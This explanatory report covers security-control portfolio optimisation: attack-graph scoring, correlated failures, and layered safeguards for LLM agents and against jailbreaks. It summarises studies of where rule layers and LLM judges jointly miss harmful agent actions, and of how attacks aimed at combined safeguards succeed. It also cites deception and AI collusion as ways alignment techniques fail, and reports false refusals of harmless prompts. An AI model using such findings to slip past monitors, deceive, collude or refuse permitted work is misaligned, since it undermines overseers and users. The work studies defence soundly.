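Most controls reduce an attacker's chances without eliminating them. If pₑ(S) is the chance that an attacker completes step e against portfolio S, one common measure of risk is

R(S) = max over all paths of ∏ pₑ(S),

where the product runs over the steps of a path. The defender chooses S to minimise the success probability of the attacker's best remaining path.

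*Optimal Security Hardening over a Probabilistic Attack Graph* (Buczkowski, Hankin and Malacaria, 2022) presents CySecTool, a program that finds the best set of controls for every possible budget. In the paper's example, the defender can afford two of four controls. Control c3 cuts an attacker's chance of success at a step to 10%, and c2 and c4 each cut it to 20%. Because c2 and c4 are equally strong, ranking controls by strength can't show which to buy with c3. Buying c4 leaves one path completely unprotected, so the attacker is certain to succeed, while buying c2 limits the attacker's chance to 20%.

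Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each step can be given a length, with harder steps being longer. The attacker takes the shortest path, and the defender tries to make the shortest path as long as possible. *Structured but Fragile* reports that a solver based on this idea typically handles graphs with 20,000 nodes in under four minutes.

Buczkowski and colleagues tested CySecTool on the industrial control system of a medium-sized utility. Engineers supplied the suspected attack paths because automatic scanning can disrupt industrial equipment. In one earlier incident, a scan made a robotic arm swing 180 degrees. The tool could choose from ten groups of controls, most with several levels. Like Khouzani and colleagues, the researchers counted direct and indirect costs separately.

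| Portfolio | Direct cost | Indirect cost | Probability of the most probable attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Low cost | 269 | 898 | 0.05 |
| Medium cost | 1,124 | 1,230 | 0.025 |
| High cost | 1,505 | 1,868 | 0.01 |
| All controls at their highest levels | 2,042 | 2,028 | 0.005 |

The low-cost portfolio achieves 83% of the possible reduction for 13% of the full direct cost. Returns diminish after that, though not at every step. Going from the low to the medium portfolio costs 855 more and adds 0.025 to the reduction. Going from medium to high costs only 381 more and adds 0.015, which is better value. A manager who stopped at the medium portfolio because returns were falling would miss that better-value step.

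The cheap portfolio also has indirect costs. Staff can no longer operate the plant remotely, and they need physical security keys and company-issued USB drives. A neighbouring portfolio lets them log in with their own devices and adds protection for the office network. It lowers the indirect cost from 898 to 762 but raises the attack probability from 0.0506 to 0.0546, a trade that many companies would accept.

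The probabilities are rough. For each attack technique, the researchers counted the examples in MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of attack methods, and divided by ten. This measures how often known hacking groups have used a technique more than how often it works. The analysts used their own judgment to grade the controls' effects on a four-point scale. The results are therefore better for comparing portfolios than for predicting how often the utility will suffer a breach.

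The measure also depends only on the most probable path. If ten independent paths each had a 5% chance of success and attackers tried them all, at least one would succeed about 40% of the time. The measure would be 5% both before and after defenders closed nine of the paths.

### Scoring a path by its hardest step

A framework for systems built on language models scores paths differently. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, published it in March and applied it to a healthcare assistant. They divide each attack into preconditions, which give the attacker a foothold, and an execution step, which exploits it. Each gets an exploitability score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard for rating software flaws:

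E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI.

The four factors stand for how closely the attacker must approach the system, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user has to take part. A higher score means an easier attack. When the attacker has several alternatives, the framework uses the easiest. For a sequence, it uses the hardest step:

E(path) = min{E(preconditions), E(execution)}.

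In the case study, the final score is this number plus 3.60 for the impact of the attack, rounded up to one decimal place.

One of the paths runs through the orchestrator, the software that passes tasks between the model and its tools. The preconditions are weaknesses such as poor authentication, and the execution step includes inserting unauthorised tasks. The researchers compared four ways of defending it:

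| What the defender hardens | Preconditions | Execution | Path | Final score | Cost level of each control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Main preconditions | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 2–4 |
| All preconditions | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 3–4 |
| Execution only | 3.89 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |
| Both | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 3–4 |

Hardening the execution step lowers the score from 7.5 to 5.3. Buying a second set of controls to harden the preconditions as well leaves the score at 5.3, because the scoring rule uses the difficulty of the hardest step, which is still execution.

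Multiplication would give a different answer. CVSS scores are not probabilities, but suppose they were proportional to an attacker's chance of success at each step. Hardening the execution step would then leave 1.62/3.89, or 42%, of the original risk. Hardening both steps would leave 42% of 42%, or about 17%, so the second set of controls would remove more than half of the remaining risk.

The better rule depends on why attackers fail. If they fail for lack of skill, anyone who can manage the hardest step can manage the others, and taking the minimum is reasonable. If the steps fail for unrelated reasons, multiplying is correct. Most real attacks probably fall in between, so a company that relies on the minimum will tend to buy too few layers.

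Nagaraja and Bahsi see the rule as an advantage because it helps companies avoid paying twice for the same reduction, though they accept that extra controls can serve as a fail-safe. By their own figures, a fail-safe can be valuable. If the execution controls stopped working, the score would return to 7.5 for a company that had bought only those controls but stay at 5.3 for one that had also hardened the preconditions.

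Hardening the execution step isn't always the best choice, either. On the prompt injection path, it lowers the score only to 5.9, while hardening all the preconditions lowers it to 5.3. Adding human approval, the most expensive control, then leaves the score unchanged.

The framework is also a poor guide to which path to close first, since 13 of the 15 undefended paths it covers have the same score of 7.5. Logging and monitoring don't affect the score, because they don't make a single successful attack harder. The researchers recommend them anyway, but an optimiser that used only this score would never select them.

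### Language models as portfolio selectors

*Structured but Fragile*, from August 2026, tests whether language models can themselves choose portfolios of controls from attack graphs. The researchers built seven graphs from documented types of attack, including ransomware, payment card theft and cloud intrusion. The smallest had six nodes and two paths, and the largest had 30 nodes and 44 paths. They set three or four budgets for each graph, which gave 27 cases.

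The researchers gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok the full graph, the steps that each control affects, the costs and the budgets. They then compared the models' choices with those of an exact optimiser and two simple rules. One rule prioritised controls only by their effectiveness, and the other only by the number of steps they affect.

All four models came close to the optimum on the first four graphs, but there was a clear gap on the other three, which were mostly larger. Part of the gap may be because the models received only high, medium or low ratings for each control's effectiveness and for the confidence in that rating, while the optimiser used exact numbers. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, are also older than today's best, so the gap may have narrowed.

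The models were less reliable when they judged portfolios. They graded anonymous portfolios from "very bad" (1) to "excellent" (6). A correlation of −1 between a portfolio's risk and its average grade would mean perfect agreement. The correlation was −0.87 on the smallest graph but only −0.27 on the largest. Of the four models, Claude produced the portfolios closest to the optimum, but they received the lowest grades.

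Labelling a deliberately poor portfolio "optimal defender" raised its average grade from 1.76 to 3.44, and it then beat the true optimum in 26% of comparisons. Without the graph or the names of the controls, the models gave their highest grades to the portfolio that simply bought the most effective controls. A company that asks a model to review a plan should therefore supply the graph and not hint at which plan it prefers.

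In one version of the test, all four models chose a plan for protecting payment cards that prioritised point-to-point encryption, which encrypts card data as soon as the payment terminal reads it. Another plan had a lower risk on the graph, so the models were wrong by the rules of the test. But security experts widely regard point-to-point encryption as a strong control for this threat, and such outside knowledge could be useful when a graph is incomplete.

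The models did better when asked to write a program that solves the problem. On 36 random graphs with up to 90 nodes, each program found an optimal portfolio whenever it finished. Gemini's program ran out of time on seven graphs and ChatGPT's on one. On the largest graphs, the fastest programs, written by Grok and Claude, took about eight times as long as the purpose-built solver.

The researchers also had the models reconstruct the attack graphs from a description of the threat and a list of controls. The reconstructions scored 7.6 out of 10 for overall accuracy, or 6.0 when the models saw only the names of the controls. These scores are probably too high, because the prompt gave the exact number of nodes and steps and the same four models did the scoring. Even so, a model's draft could help a company find a path it had overlooked, such as the stolen administrator account.

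## Safeguards and risks that are not independent

The formula for expected loss multiplies the miss rates of the chosen controls. This is correct only if a miss by one control does not make a miss by another more likely. Dependence between safeguards that face the same attack therefore changes the average loss. Losses can also depend on one another, as when a single stolen key leads to both a data leak and a fraudulent refund. This makes bad years worse and good years better without changing the average.

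### Losses that arrive together

World Finance's *Correlated risks* describes two insurance policies, each with a 10% chance of a $100 loss. If the losses are independent, there is a 1% chance (0.1 × 0.1) that both occur, an 18% chance that exactly one occurs, and an 81% chance that neither occurs. If a single event such as an earthquake causes both losses or neither, the chance that both occur is 10%.

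Suppose two risks each have a 10% chance of causing a $100 loss. The expected total loss is $20 whether the risks are independent or always occur together, because expected losses add up regardless of correlation. An organisation that minimises expected loss would therefore buy the same controls in both cases. But the standard deviation rises from about $42 if the risks are independent to $60 if they always occur together. If a $200 loss would bankrupt the organisation, the correlation matters a great deal, because it raises the probability of that loss from 1% to 10%.

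Attacks can also cluster in time, for instance after someone discovers a flaw in widely used software. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much a company gains by planning for this clustering. In the model, attacks start at a rate of 27 a year. Each attack raises the annual rate by 9, and this increase fades with a half-life of about 17 days. This produces an average of about 61 attacks in the first year. The company can adjust its security spending after each attack.

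Callegaro and colleagues compared this flexible policy with one that assumes a constant rate of attack. When the constant rate was the correct average of 61, allowing for clusters of attacks improved the net benefit by only 0.04% to 0.6% for a company starting with no added security. When the company assumed a rate of 27, which was too low, the improvement was 7.6% to 11.4%. They explain that the calculation counts losses in proportion to their size, so getting the average right captures nearly all the benefit.

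Clustering matters more to anyone who dislikes uncertainty. Without new investment, the model's expected loss is about $395,000 a year, with a standard deviation of about $119,000. If the same average number of attacks arrived independently, the paper's variance formula would give a standard deviation of only about $66,000. An insurer that sets its premium at the expected loss plus 0.3 standard deviations would charge about $431,000 with clusters and $415,000 without them. The model assumes that breaches cost no more during a cluster than at other times. The researchers acknowledge that this may be wrong, in which case clustering would also raise the expected loss.

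Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, argues that buying measures from the top of a priority list does not give the greatest benefit when they reduce risk by uncertain but correlated amounts. The argument applies to scoring systems for software flaws, terrorism and business risks, among others.

For example, suppose a company can afford two of three monitoring services, and each has a 50% chance of working against next year's attacks. Services A1 and A2 use the same threat data, so either both work or neither does, and each prevents $100,000 of losses if it works. Service B uses different data, so its success is independent of theirs, and it prevents $90,000 if it works. Any sensible score for individual services ranks A1 and A2 equally, above B. Buying A1 and A2 prevents $100,000 on average but has a 50% chance of preventing nothing. Buying A1 and B prevents $95,000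 on average and has only a 25% chance of preventing nothing.

A company that might not survive a bad year may well prefer A1 and B, which the ranking cannot select. A company that cares only about the average should still follow the ranking here, because the average reductions add up. Cox recommends portfolio optimisation instead of ranking, but that helps with this problem only if its objective gives extra weight to large losses, because minimising expected loss would select A1 and A2 again.

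### Two safeguards and one attack

Now suppose that two safeguards examine the same attack, and it succeeds only if both miss it. Let X₁ be 1 if the first safeguard misses and 0 if it doesn't, and define X₂ in the same way for the second. Their averages are the miss rates p₁ and p₂, and their variances are p₁(1 − p₁) and p₂(1 − p₂). The product X₁X₂ is 1 only when both safeguards miss, so its average is the joint miss rate P. By definition, the correlation between the misses is

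ρ = (P − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Rearranging gives

P = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Multiplying miss rates is the special case in which ρ is 0. If each safeguard misses 10% of attacks, the results are:

| Correlation | Joint miss rate | Share of the first safeguard's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

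If the attacks would cost $1 million a year without controls, a correlation of 0.6 raises the expected loss from $10,000 to $64,000. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that correlation reduces the benefit of a second safeguard but doesn't remove it, as long as the second catches anything that the first misses.

A low correlation between two safeguards' misses can be misleading when their miss rates are very different. Suppose one safeguard misses 1% of attacks and the other misses 13%, including every attack the first one misses. The second safeguard adds nothing, yet the correlation is only 0.26. Comparing the joint miss rate with the lower of the two miss rates shows the problem, because both are 1%.

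Reliability engineers have long studied one source of correlation, common-cause failure, in which a single fault disables several safeguards, such as when two judges run on the same cloud service and it goes down. Engineers usually measure this with the beta factor, which Yang describes as the probability that a common cause disables the other safeguards too. If each judge is unavailable 1% of the time and the beta factor is 0.2, both are unavailable at the same time about 0.2% of the time, compared with 0.01% if they failed independently. Moving one judge to another service would help much more than adding a third judge on the same service.

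### Hard cases

Safeguards can also fail together without sharing any component. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that differences in difficulty between cases are enough to make independently developed programs fail on the same ones. Their reasoning applies equally to safeguards. Let θ(x) be the chance that an independently developed safeguard misses case x. Two such safeguards both miss it with probability θ(x)², and averaging over all cases gives

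P = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the prediction from multiplying miss rates. The second is zero only if every case is equally difficult.

Suppose nine attacks in ten are easy and a safeguard misses 2% of them, while the tenth is hard and a safeguard misses it 82% of the time. Each safeguard then misses 10% of attacks overall. Together, two safeguards miss

0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² ≈ 6.8%,

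nearly seven times the 1% that multiplication predicts. Yet among the easy attacks the two fail independently, and the same is true among the hard ones.

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in an experiment published in 1986. Some engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, so that the other versions could outvote a faulty one. Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification, then ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

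Safeguards that work in different ways may tend to miss different cases. If two safeguards miss case x with probabilities θ₁(x) and θ₂(x), and their average miss rates are p₁ and p₂, then the rate at which both miss is p₁p₂ plus the covariance of θ₁ and θ₂ across cases. The covariance is positive when both tend to miss the same cases, and negative when each tends to catch the cases the other misses. A pair with negative covariance lets fewer cases past both safeguards than independence predicts, but a buyer cannot assume the covariance is negative just because the safeguards look different.

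### Rules and judges as gates for agent actions

Yang measured the overlap between the rule layer with 174 patterns and four LLM judges on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as commands and file changes. Of these actions, 560 should be blocked. The judges were GPT-5.5 and three Claude models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. They did not see the description of each action, because many descriptions revealed the correct response.

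Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions, or 10.5%. If their errors were independent, about six actions (1.1%) would have got past both models, but 29 (5.2%) did, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. The rule layer missed 75 actions. Opus also missed seven of these, or 1.3% of all harmful actions, close to the 1.4% expected if the two safeguards' errors were independent.

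These figures count a harmful action as caught if the safeguard referred it to a person. If nobody will review those referrals, they should count as misses. GPT-5.5 referred so many harmful actions that its miss rate rises from 1.4% to 9.8% under this stricter rule. Five of Yang's conclusions depended on which rule applied, so a company should decide who will handle referrals before it compares safeguards. The figures below use the stricter rule.

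To express the overlap, Yang calculates how many independent safeguards would give the same joint miss rate. If g is the geometric mean of the safeguards' miss rates, the number of equivalent layers is

n = ln P / ln g.

This means that gⁿ = P. Two independent safeguards give n = 2. Two with equal miss rates that miss exactly the same cases give n = 1. The results include:

| Safeguards | Actions missed by all of them (of 560) | Equivalent layers |
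|---|---|---|
| Opus and Sonnet | 53 | 1.22 |
| Haiku and Opus | 35 | 1.32 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 32 | 1.44 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rule layer and Haiku | 14 | 1.86 |
| Rule layer and GPT-5.5 | 10 | 1.88 |
| Rule layer and Opus | 7 | 2.09 |
| Rule layer and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 |

The rule layer with any one judge let through fewer harmful actions than all four judges together. Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Yang paired a DeepSeek judge with each of the other four on a subset of the actions. These pairs were worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, while DeepSeek with the rule layer was worth 1.83.

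The pattern also held when Yang repeated the tests with fixed versions of the Claude models, although individual miss rates changed a lot. Sonnet 5 had missed 95 harmful actions under the more lenient rule, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. Pairs of judges were still worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers under the stricter rule, and the rule layer with a judge was worth 1.88 to 2.18.

The results do not prove that rules and judges fail independently. Yang tested statistically whether any association between their failures was small enough to ignore, and no pair passed after correction for the number of tests. The evidence was weaker on commands from another team's collection, where every safeguard missed most of the 558 cases. There, the misses of the rule layer and each judge were only about midway between complete overlap and independence.

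A safeguard can also be independent and still weak. The rule layer missed 52.9% of 87 harmful actions involving cloud systems, login details and similar matters, because its patterns were not written for them. Even if it were independent of a second safeguard, it would let through about half of the actions of this kind that the second one missed. No attacker adapted to the safeguards in these tests, so the joint miss rates are of little use for predicting how the safeguards would perform against someone who knows the rules and writes an action to avoid them.

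### Accuracy alone and value in combination

Under the stricter rule, the rule layer misses 13.9% of harmful actions and the judges miss 13.3% on average, so a company comparing test scores would consider them about equally useful. Yang added either the rule layer or the remaining judge to each possible set of three judges. The rule layer caught between 17 and 28 of the actions that the three judges had missed, averaging 21.5. The fourth judge caught between 0 and 13, averaging 5.5.

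Making the rule layer more accurate did not necessarily help. Adding a set of rules for cloud systems lowered the layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but each of the four judges had already caught every additional action it blocked. A vendor could truthfully advertise a 20% reduction in misses, but a company already using any three of these judges would gain nothing from the upgrade.

A crude blocklist with 50 patterns missed 85.7% of the harmful actions when used alone, but for each set of three judges, it caught two or three actions that all three had missed. When the blocklist was paired with a judge, the count of equivalent layers was high, at 1.91 to 1.97. However, with such unequal miss rates, the count would be at least 1.83 even if the blocklist caught nothing that the judge missed. The number of additional actions caught is therefore a better measure of a control's value.

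Yang also tried to find out why the judges missed the same actions. The actions' difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on how he counted referrals and which other safeguards he used to rate difficulty. The rest need not come from a shared blind spot. Disguised commands, such as encoded ones, were one possible shared blind spot, but two judges missed these together less often than they missed plain commands.

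### Three meanings of "fail together"

The study by Alotaibi and Ahmed, from August 2026, shows that even the phrase "fail together" needs care. They tested seven safeguards against jailbreaks:

- a filter for improbable wording;
- a check for unusual tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes;
- a guard model;
- two probes, which classify a prompt from the model's internal activity, one at an early layer of the network and one at a middle layer;
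- a standing instruction that encourages refusals;
- a method that runs several altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote.

The main tests used Vicuna, an older open model with weak safety training, and 100 harmful requests. The researchers distinguish three questions:

| Question | What the test holds fixed |
|---|---|
| Can an attacker get the same request past each safeguard, using a different prompt for each? | The request |
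| Do both safeguards miss the same prompt? | The prompt |
| How often does an attack on the whole combination succeed? | Nothing; the attacker can aim at the combination |

The joint-miss formula for two deployed safeguards depends on how often both miss the same prompt. Testing each safeguard against an attack prepared specially for it does not measure this. A prompt that evades the wording filter may be easy for the guard model to catch, so each safeguard can miss some version of a request even if no single prompt gets past both.

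To help interpret the correlations across requests, Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the same attack several times on the model with no safeguard, from different random starting points. Two runs tended to succeed on the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.620. Pairs of safeguards, excluding the guard model, had correlations between 0.488 and 0.646. Only five of these 15 pairs exceeded 0.620, and the no-safeguard correlation itself varied between 0.564 and 0.658.

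In this test, much of the correlation between safeguards came from the requests, because the model answered some much more readily than others. The attack produced a correlation of about 0.6 even without any safeguards, so a correlation of that size between two safeguards does not by itself show a weakness in both designs. After the researchers accounted for how often each request succeeded without a safeguard, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a reduction of 71%. In a statistical model that gave each request its own level of difficulty, difficulty accounted for 83% of the correlation.

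The effect of difficulty varies between models. On Llama-2, which has stronger safety training, accounting for difficulty removed only 34% of the correlation. Without safeguards, the attack succeeded on about 15 of the 100 requests on Llama-2, compared with 74 on Vicuna.

The guard model's correlations with the other safeguards were close to zero, between 0.014 and 0.110. It blocked nearly everything in these tests, so it had too few misses to coincide with theirs. The low correlations result from its strength against this attack and do not show that its design is unusually different.

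When all seven safeguards received the same 800 attack prompts, some correlations between their results reached 1.000. The wording filter and the early-layer probe blocked no prompts, so their results were perfectly correlated with each other and with those of the unprotected model. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its results still had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the unprotected model, because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. Test records should therefore include the results without any safeguard, so that evaluators don't credit a control with stopping attacks that would have failed without it.

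Finally, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked combinations of safeguards directly. They counted the requests that had got past all six safeguards other than the guard model in separate tests, which gave a predicted attack success rate of 47% against the combination. The actual rate was 57%, compared with 65% against the strongest of the six alone. None of the four pairs they tested did better than its stronger safeguard alone.

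The 47% prediction already includes any overlap between the safeguards' weaknesses, so correlation cannot explain the gap. The researchers attribute the gap to interactions, because the standing instruction and the voting method change what the model and other safeguards receive. The attacker could also search for prompts that worked against the combination.

Interactions also increased refusals of harmless prompts. When the seven safeguards were tested separately on 100 such prompts, at least one safeguard refused 60 of them. This was fewer than the 81 expected if their errors were independent, because many of the false refusals fell on the same prompts. But the combined safeguards refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own.

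### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

AI developers face a similar problem when they combine techniques for making a model behave safely. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. If a disaster happens only when all ten fail, its probability is one in ten billion if the failures are independent but 10% if they are perfectly correlated, which is worse than relying on a single technique with a 1% chance of failing.

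Even an unlikely common cause of failure matters. If there is a 1% chance of some condition that defeats all ten techniques, the probability of disaster is at least 1%, however reliable the combination is otherwise.

Dung and Mai assessed seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail:

- cost: developers are unwilling to accept the expense or loss of performance;
- capability: AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps;
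- deception: models learn early in training to pretend to be safe;
- collusion: AI systems cooperate to defeat the technique;
- narrow training: later training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave broadly;
- judging: checking work is not much easier than doing it;
- carry-over: safe behaviour in training does not extend to new situations.

"Yes" in the table means that the condition could defeat the technique:

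| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Narrow training | Judging | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback: people rate a model's answers | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback: an AI rates them using written principles | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
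| Debate: two AIs argue before a human judge | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering: developers adjust internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI: a system explains and predicts without pursuing goals | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification: a person divides tasks among AIs, and training passes on the combined skill | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

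The three techniques in the top rows of the table, which fit most easily into current practice, share five weaknesses. A developer that combined them would have three layers of protection, but any one of those weaknesses could make all three fail. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better because they share only one weakness in the table, carry-over. Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour techniques with unusual weaknesses over ones that fail less often but in the same circumstances as the rest. Yang's results for the rule layer support this reasoning.

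The table is a rough guide. The researchers call their analysis exploratory, and "Yes" means only that the chance of failure is not negligible. They filled in the entries by argument, and some are debatable. For instance, the table lists neither deception nor collusion as a weakness of iterated amplification, but the researchers write that it may be prone to both. Cost differs from the other weaknesses because adding a cheap technique to an expensive one does not make the expensive one affordable. A combination is therefore at least as exposed to this problem as its most expensive member.

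### Choosing from case-by-case records

When safeguards' misses are correlated, their individual miss rates are not enough to calculate a portfolio's miss rate, but choosing a portfolio need not be difficult. A company can test every safeguard on the same cases and record which cases each one catches. For any portfolio, it can then count the cases that at least one of its safeguards catches. This count is exactly the number the portfolio would have caught in the test if the safeguards judge the same inputs, do not alter them, and can each block a case alone.

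The number of cases that at least one safeguard catches is submodular, like the number of attacks that a set of guard models blocks, because a new safeguard adds only the cases that all the others miss. This reasoning uses no probabilities, so it holds regardless of correlations. It also holds if each case is weighted by its frequency and damage.

Choosing the best portfolio from such records is called the budgeted maximum coverage problem. Let xⱼ be 1 if the company buys safeguard j at cost cⱼ, and let yᵢ be 1 if the portfolio catches case i, which has weight wᵢ. With a budget of B, the company has to

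maximise Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ

subject to Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ ≤ B,

yᵢ ≤ the sum of xⱼ over the safeguards that catch case i,

where every xⱼ and yᵢ is 0 or 1.

Under the last constraint, the company can count a case only if it buys at least one safeguard that catches it. The problem is NP-hard in general, but the guarantees for greedy selection apply, and exact solvers can often handle a realistic number of safeguards.

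The larger reduction is in testing. With 28 safeguards and 560 cases, the company needs 28 × 560 = 15,680 verdicts, one for each safeguard on each case. From these it can calculate the value of all 268 million portfolios without assembling any of them.

Yang's results show how much the records can change the choice. Suppose all five safeguards cost the same and the company can afford two. Alone, GPT-5.5 misses 55 harmful actions, Opus 61, Haiku 76, the rule layer 78 and Sonnet 107. Some of the possible pairs are:

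| Pair | Joint misses predicted by multiplication | Joint misses measured |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 6.0 | 27 |
| GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 7.5 | 31 |
| GPT-5.5 and rule layer | 7.7 | 10 |
| Haiku and Opus | 8.3 | 35 |
| Opus and rule layer | 8.5 | 7 |

The two safeguards with the best individual scores are GPT-5.5 and Opus. Multiplying miss rates selects the same pair, which misses 27 harmful actions. Greedy selection from the records also starts with GPT-5.5, but then adds the rule layer because it catches the most of the remaining harmful actions, and this pair misses ten. Checking every pair shows that Opus and the rule layer are the best combination, missing seven, although multiplying miss rates ranked them fifth.

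The company can also limit false alarms by adding harmless cases to the test and requiring that the portfolio refuse no more than, say, 2% of them. A case counts as refused if any chosen safeguard refuses it. An exact solver can include this refusal limit, but the guarantees for greedy selection no longer apply.

The records have to match the way the safeguards will work. Results from attacks prepared separately for each safeguard are unsuitable because they describe different inputs. Each case should also be a single attempt. If each case is instead a goal that an attacker may attempt many times, as in Luo and Han's work, submodularity can fail even when the safeguards don't alter anything.

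Safeguards that rewrite prompts or change the model's instructions need separate treatment. If the company is considering one such safeguard, it can test the other controls with and without that safeguard, then solve the selection problem for each set of records. This doubles the testing, and each further safeguard of this kind can double it again. If there are many, the company can use the records to choose a few promising combinations and test those directly.

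Finally, the portfolio that does best on a particular set of cases may be ahead partly by chance. The two best pairs in the example differ by only three actions out of 560. Choosing among millions of portfolios makes lucky results more likely, so the company should leave some cases out of the selection and test the winner on them.

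## Where the probabilities come from and how far they can be trusted

Tests can measure only one of the inputs to an expected loss, the share of attacks that each control lets through. A company has to estimate how often attacks happen and how much damage they do from records of past incidents, which are scarce for AI systems, or from expert judgement.

### What a test can show

With access control in place, the test assistant of Moulton and colleagues leaked no personal data in 50 attempts. They estimated the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1/52, or 1.9%, using a formula known as Laplace's rule. A much weaker control could have passed the same test. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes in 50 attempts is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which is still 5% when p is 5.8%, the 95% upper limit. With average damage of $185,000, the expected loss per attempt is about $3,600 by Laplace's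 rule and about $10,800 at the upper limit.

If no attack succeeds in a test, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack success rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one attack in 1,000 gets through, a company would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

Laplace's rule can also distort comparisons between controls. A control that stops 50 out of 50 test attacks gets an estimated miss rate of 1.9%, and one that stops 500 out of 500 gets 0.2%. An optimiser would rate the second nearly ten times better, although the only known difference between them is the number of attacks they were tested on.

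These figures hold only if the attempts are independent, but a scanning program may send many variants of a few prompts. If the 50 attempts were ten variants of each of five prompts, and the variants of each prompt always succeeded or failed together, the test would count as only five attempts and the upper limit would be 45%.

They also assume that the test attacks resemble real ones. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, discuss a study that tested Cyber Essentials, the British government's scheme of basic security measures, on paper. The researchers drew 200 software flaws at random and found that 137 of them could affect four imaginary companies. The measures at least partly mitigated 98.5% of those 137. Woods and Seymour expect the real figure to be well below that, because the researchers assumed that companies install patches promptly and chose the flaws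 at random. Attackers exploit only about 5% of known flaws, typically those that give them the most for the least effort.

The yearly loss also depends on how often attacks occur, which even a perfectly realistic test cannot show. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that an AI model's capability score is one input to a risk estimate, which also needs to cover who would attack, which targets they would choose and how the harm would come about.

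### Evidence from breaches and insurance claims

For conventional security controls, researchers can compare companies that have a control with companies that don't. Woods and Seymour collected 18 such studies, 11 from industry and seven from universities. They accepted only studies of real organisations facing real attackers. Reducing the attack surface (the parts of a system that an attacker can reach) came first most consistently, and fast patching came second. Some of the results were:

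| Control or condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Hardening: tools that enforce secure settings | Companies without it were 5.58 times as likely to have an incident |
| Software that its maker no longer supports | Companies using it were 3.69 times as likely to make an insurance claim |
| Patching | Companies with one unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to make a claim |
| Email service | 0.19% of companies running Microsoft Exchange made a claim, compared with 0.07% of those using Google's cloud email |
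| Multi-factor authentication, for single accounts | The risk of a compromised account fell by 99% |
| Multi-factor authentication, for whole companies | Companies without it were 1.44 times as likely to have an incident |
| Six basic controls together | 42% of companies reported an attack in the past year, compared with 80% without them |

Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from an app, appears to protect individual accounts almost perfectly but companies only weakly. Woods and Seymour suggest that companies apply it inconsistently, or that the large companies in the insurance data face more capable attackers. They conclude that how a company implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control. This fits poorly with a knapsack model in which each control is either bought or not and has one fixed value. A model with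 several levels for each control fits the evidence better, but few of the studies measure levels.

The figures of 5.58 and 1.44 come from Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, which the insurance broker published in 2023. Its analysts combined companies' answers to a security questionnaire with a year of American claims and incident notices, from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control they calculated a "signal strength":

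chance of an incident without the control / chance of an incident with it.

Companies that adopt a control tend to differ from the rest in other ways too, so a signal strength of 5.58 can't simply be entered in the formula for expected loss as a miss rate of 1/5.58, or 18%. Suppose that a control does nothing. Of 1,000 companies, 800 are careful and have a 2% chance of an incident, and 200 are careless and have a 10% chance. If 90% of the careful companies and 20% of the careless ones have the control, incidents will hit 2.4% of the companies with it and 7.3% of those without it. The useless control would then have a signal strength of 3.0, higher than that of any control in the Marsh McLennan study except hardening.

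The bias can also go the other way and make controls look ineffective. Banks, for example, invest heavily in security but still suffer many attacks because criminals target them more. *SoK*, Woods and Böhme's review of attempts to measure cyber risk, shows how simple statistical comparisons like this give spurious results. Size also matters. In one of the studies that Woods and Seymour collected, the number of addresses and domains that web-hosting companies managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks, and adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

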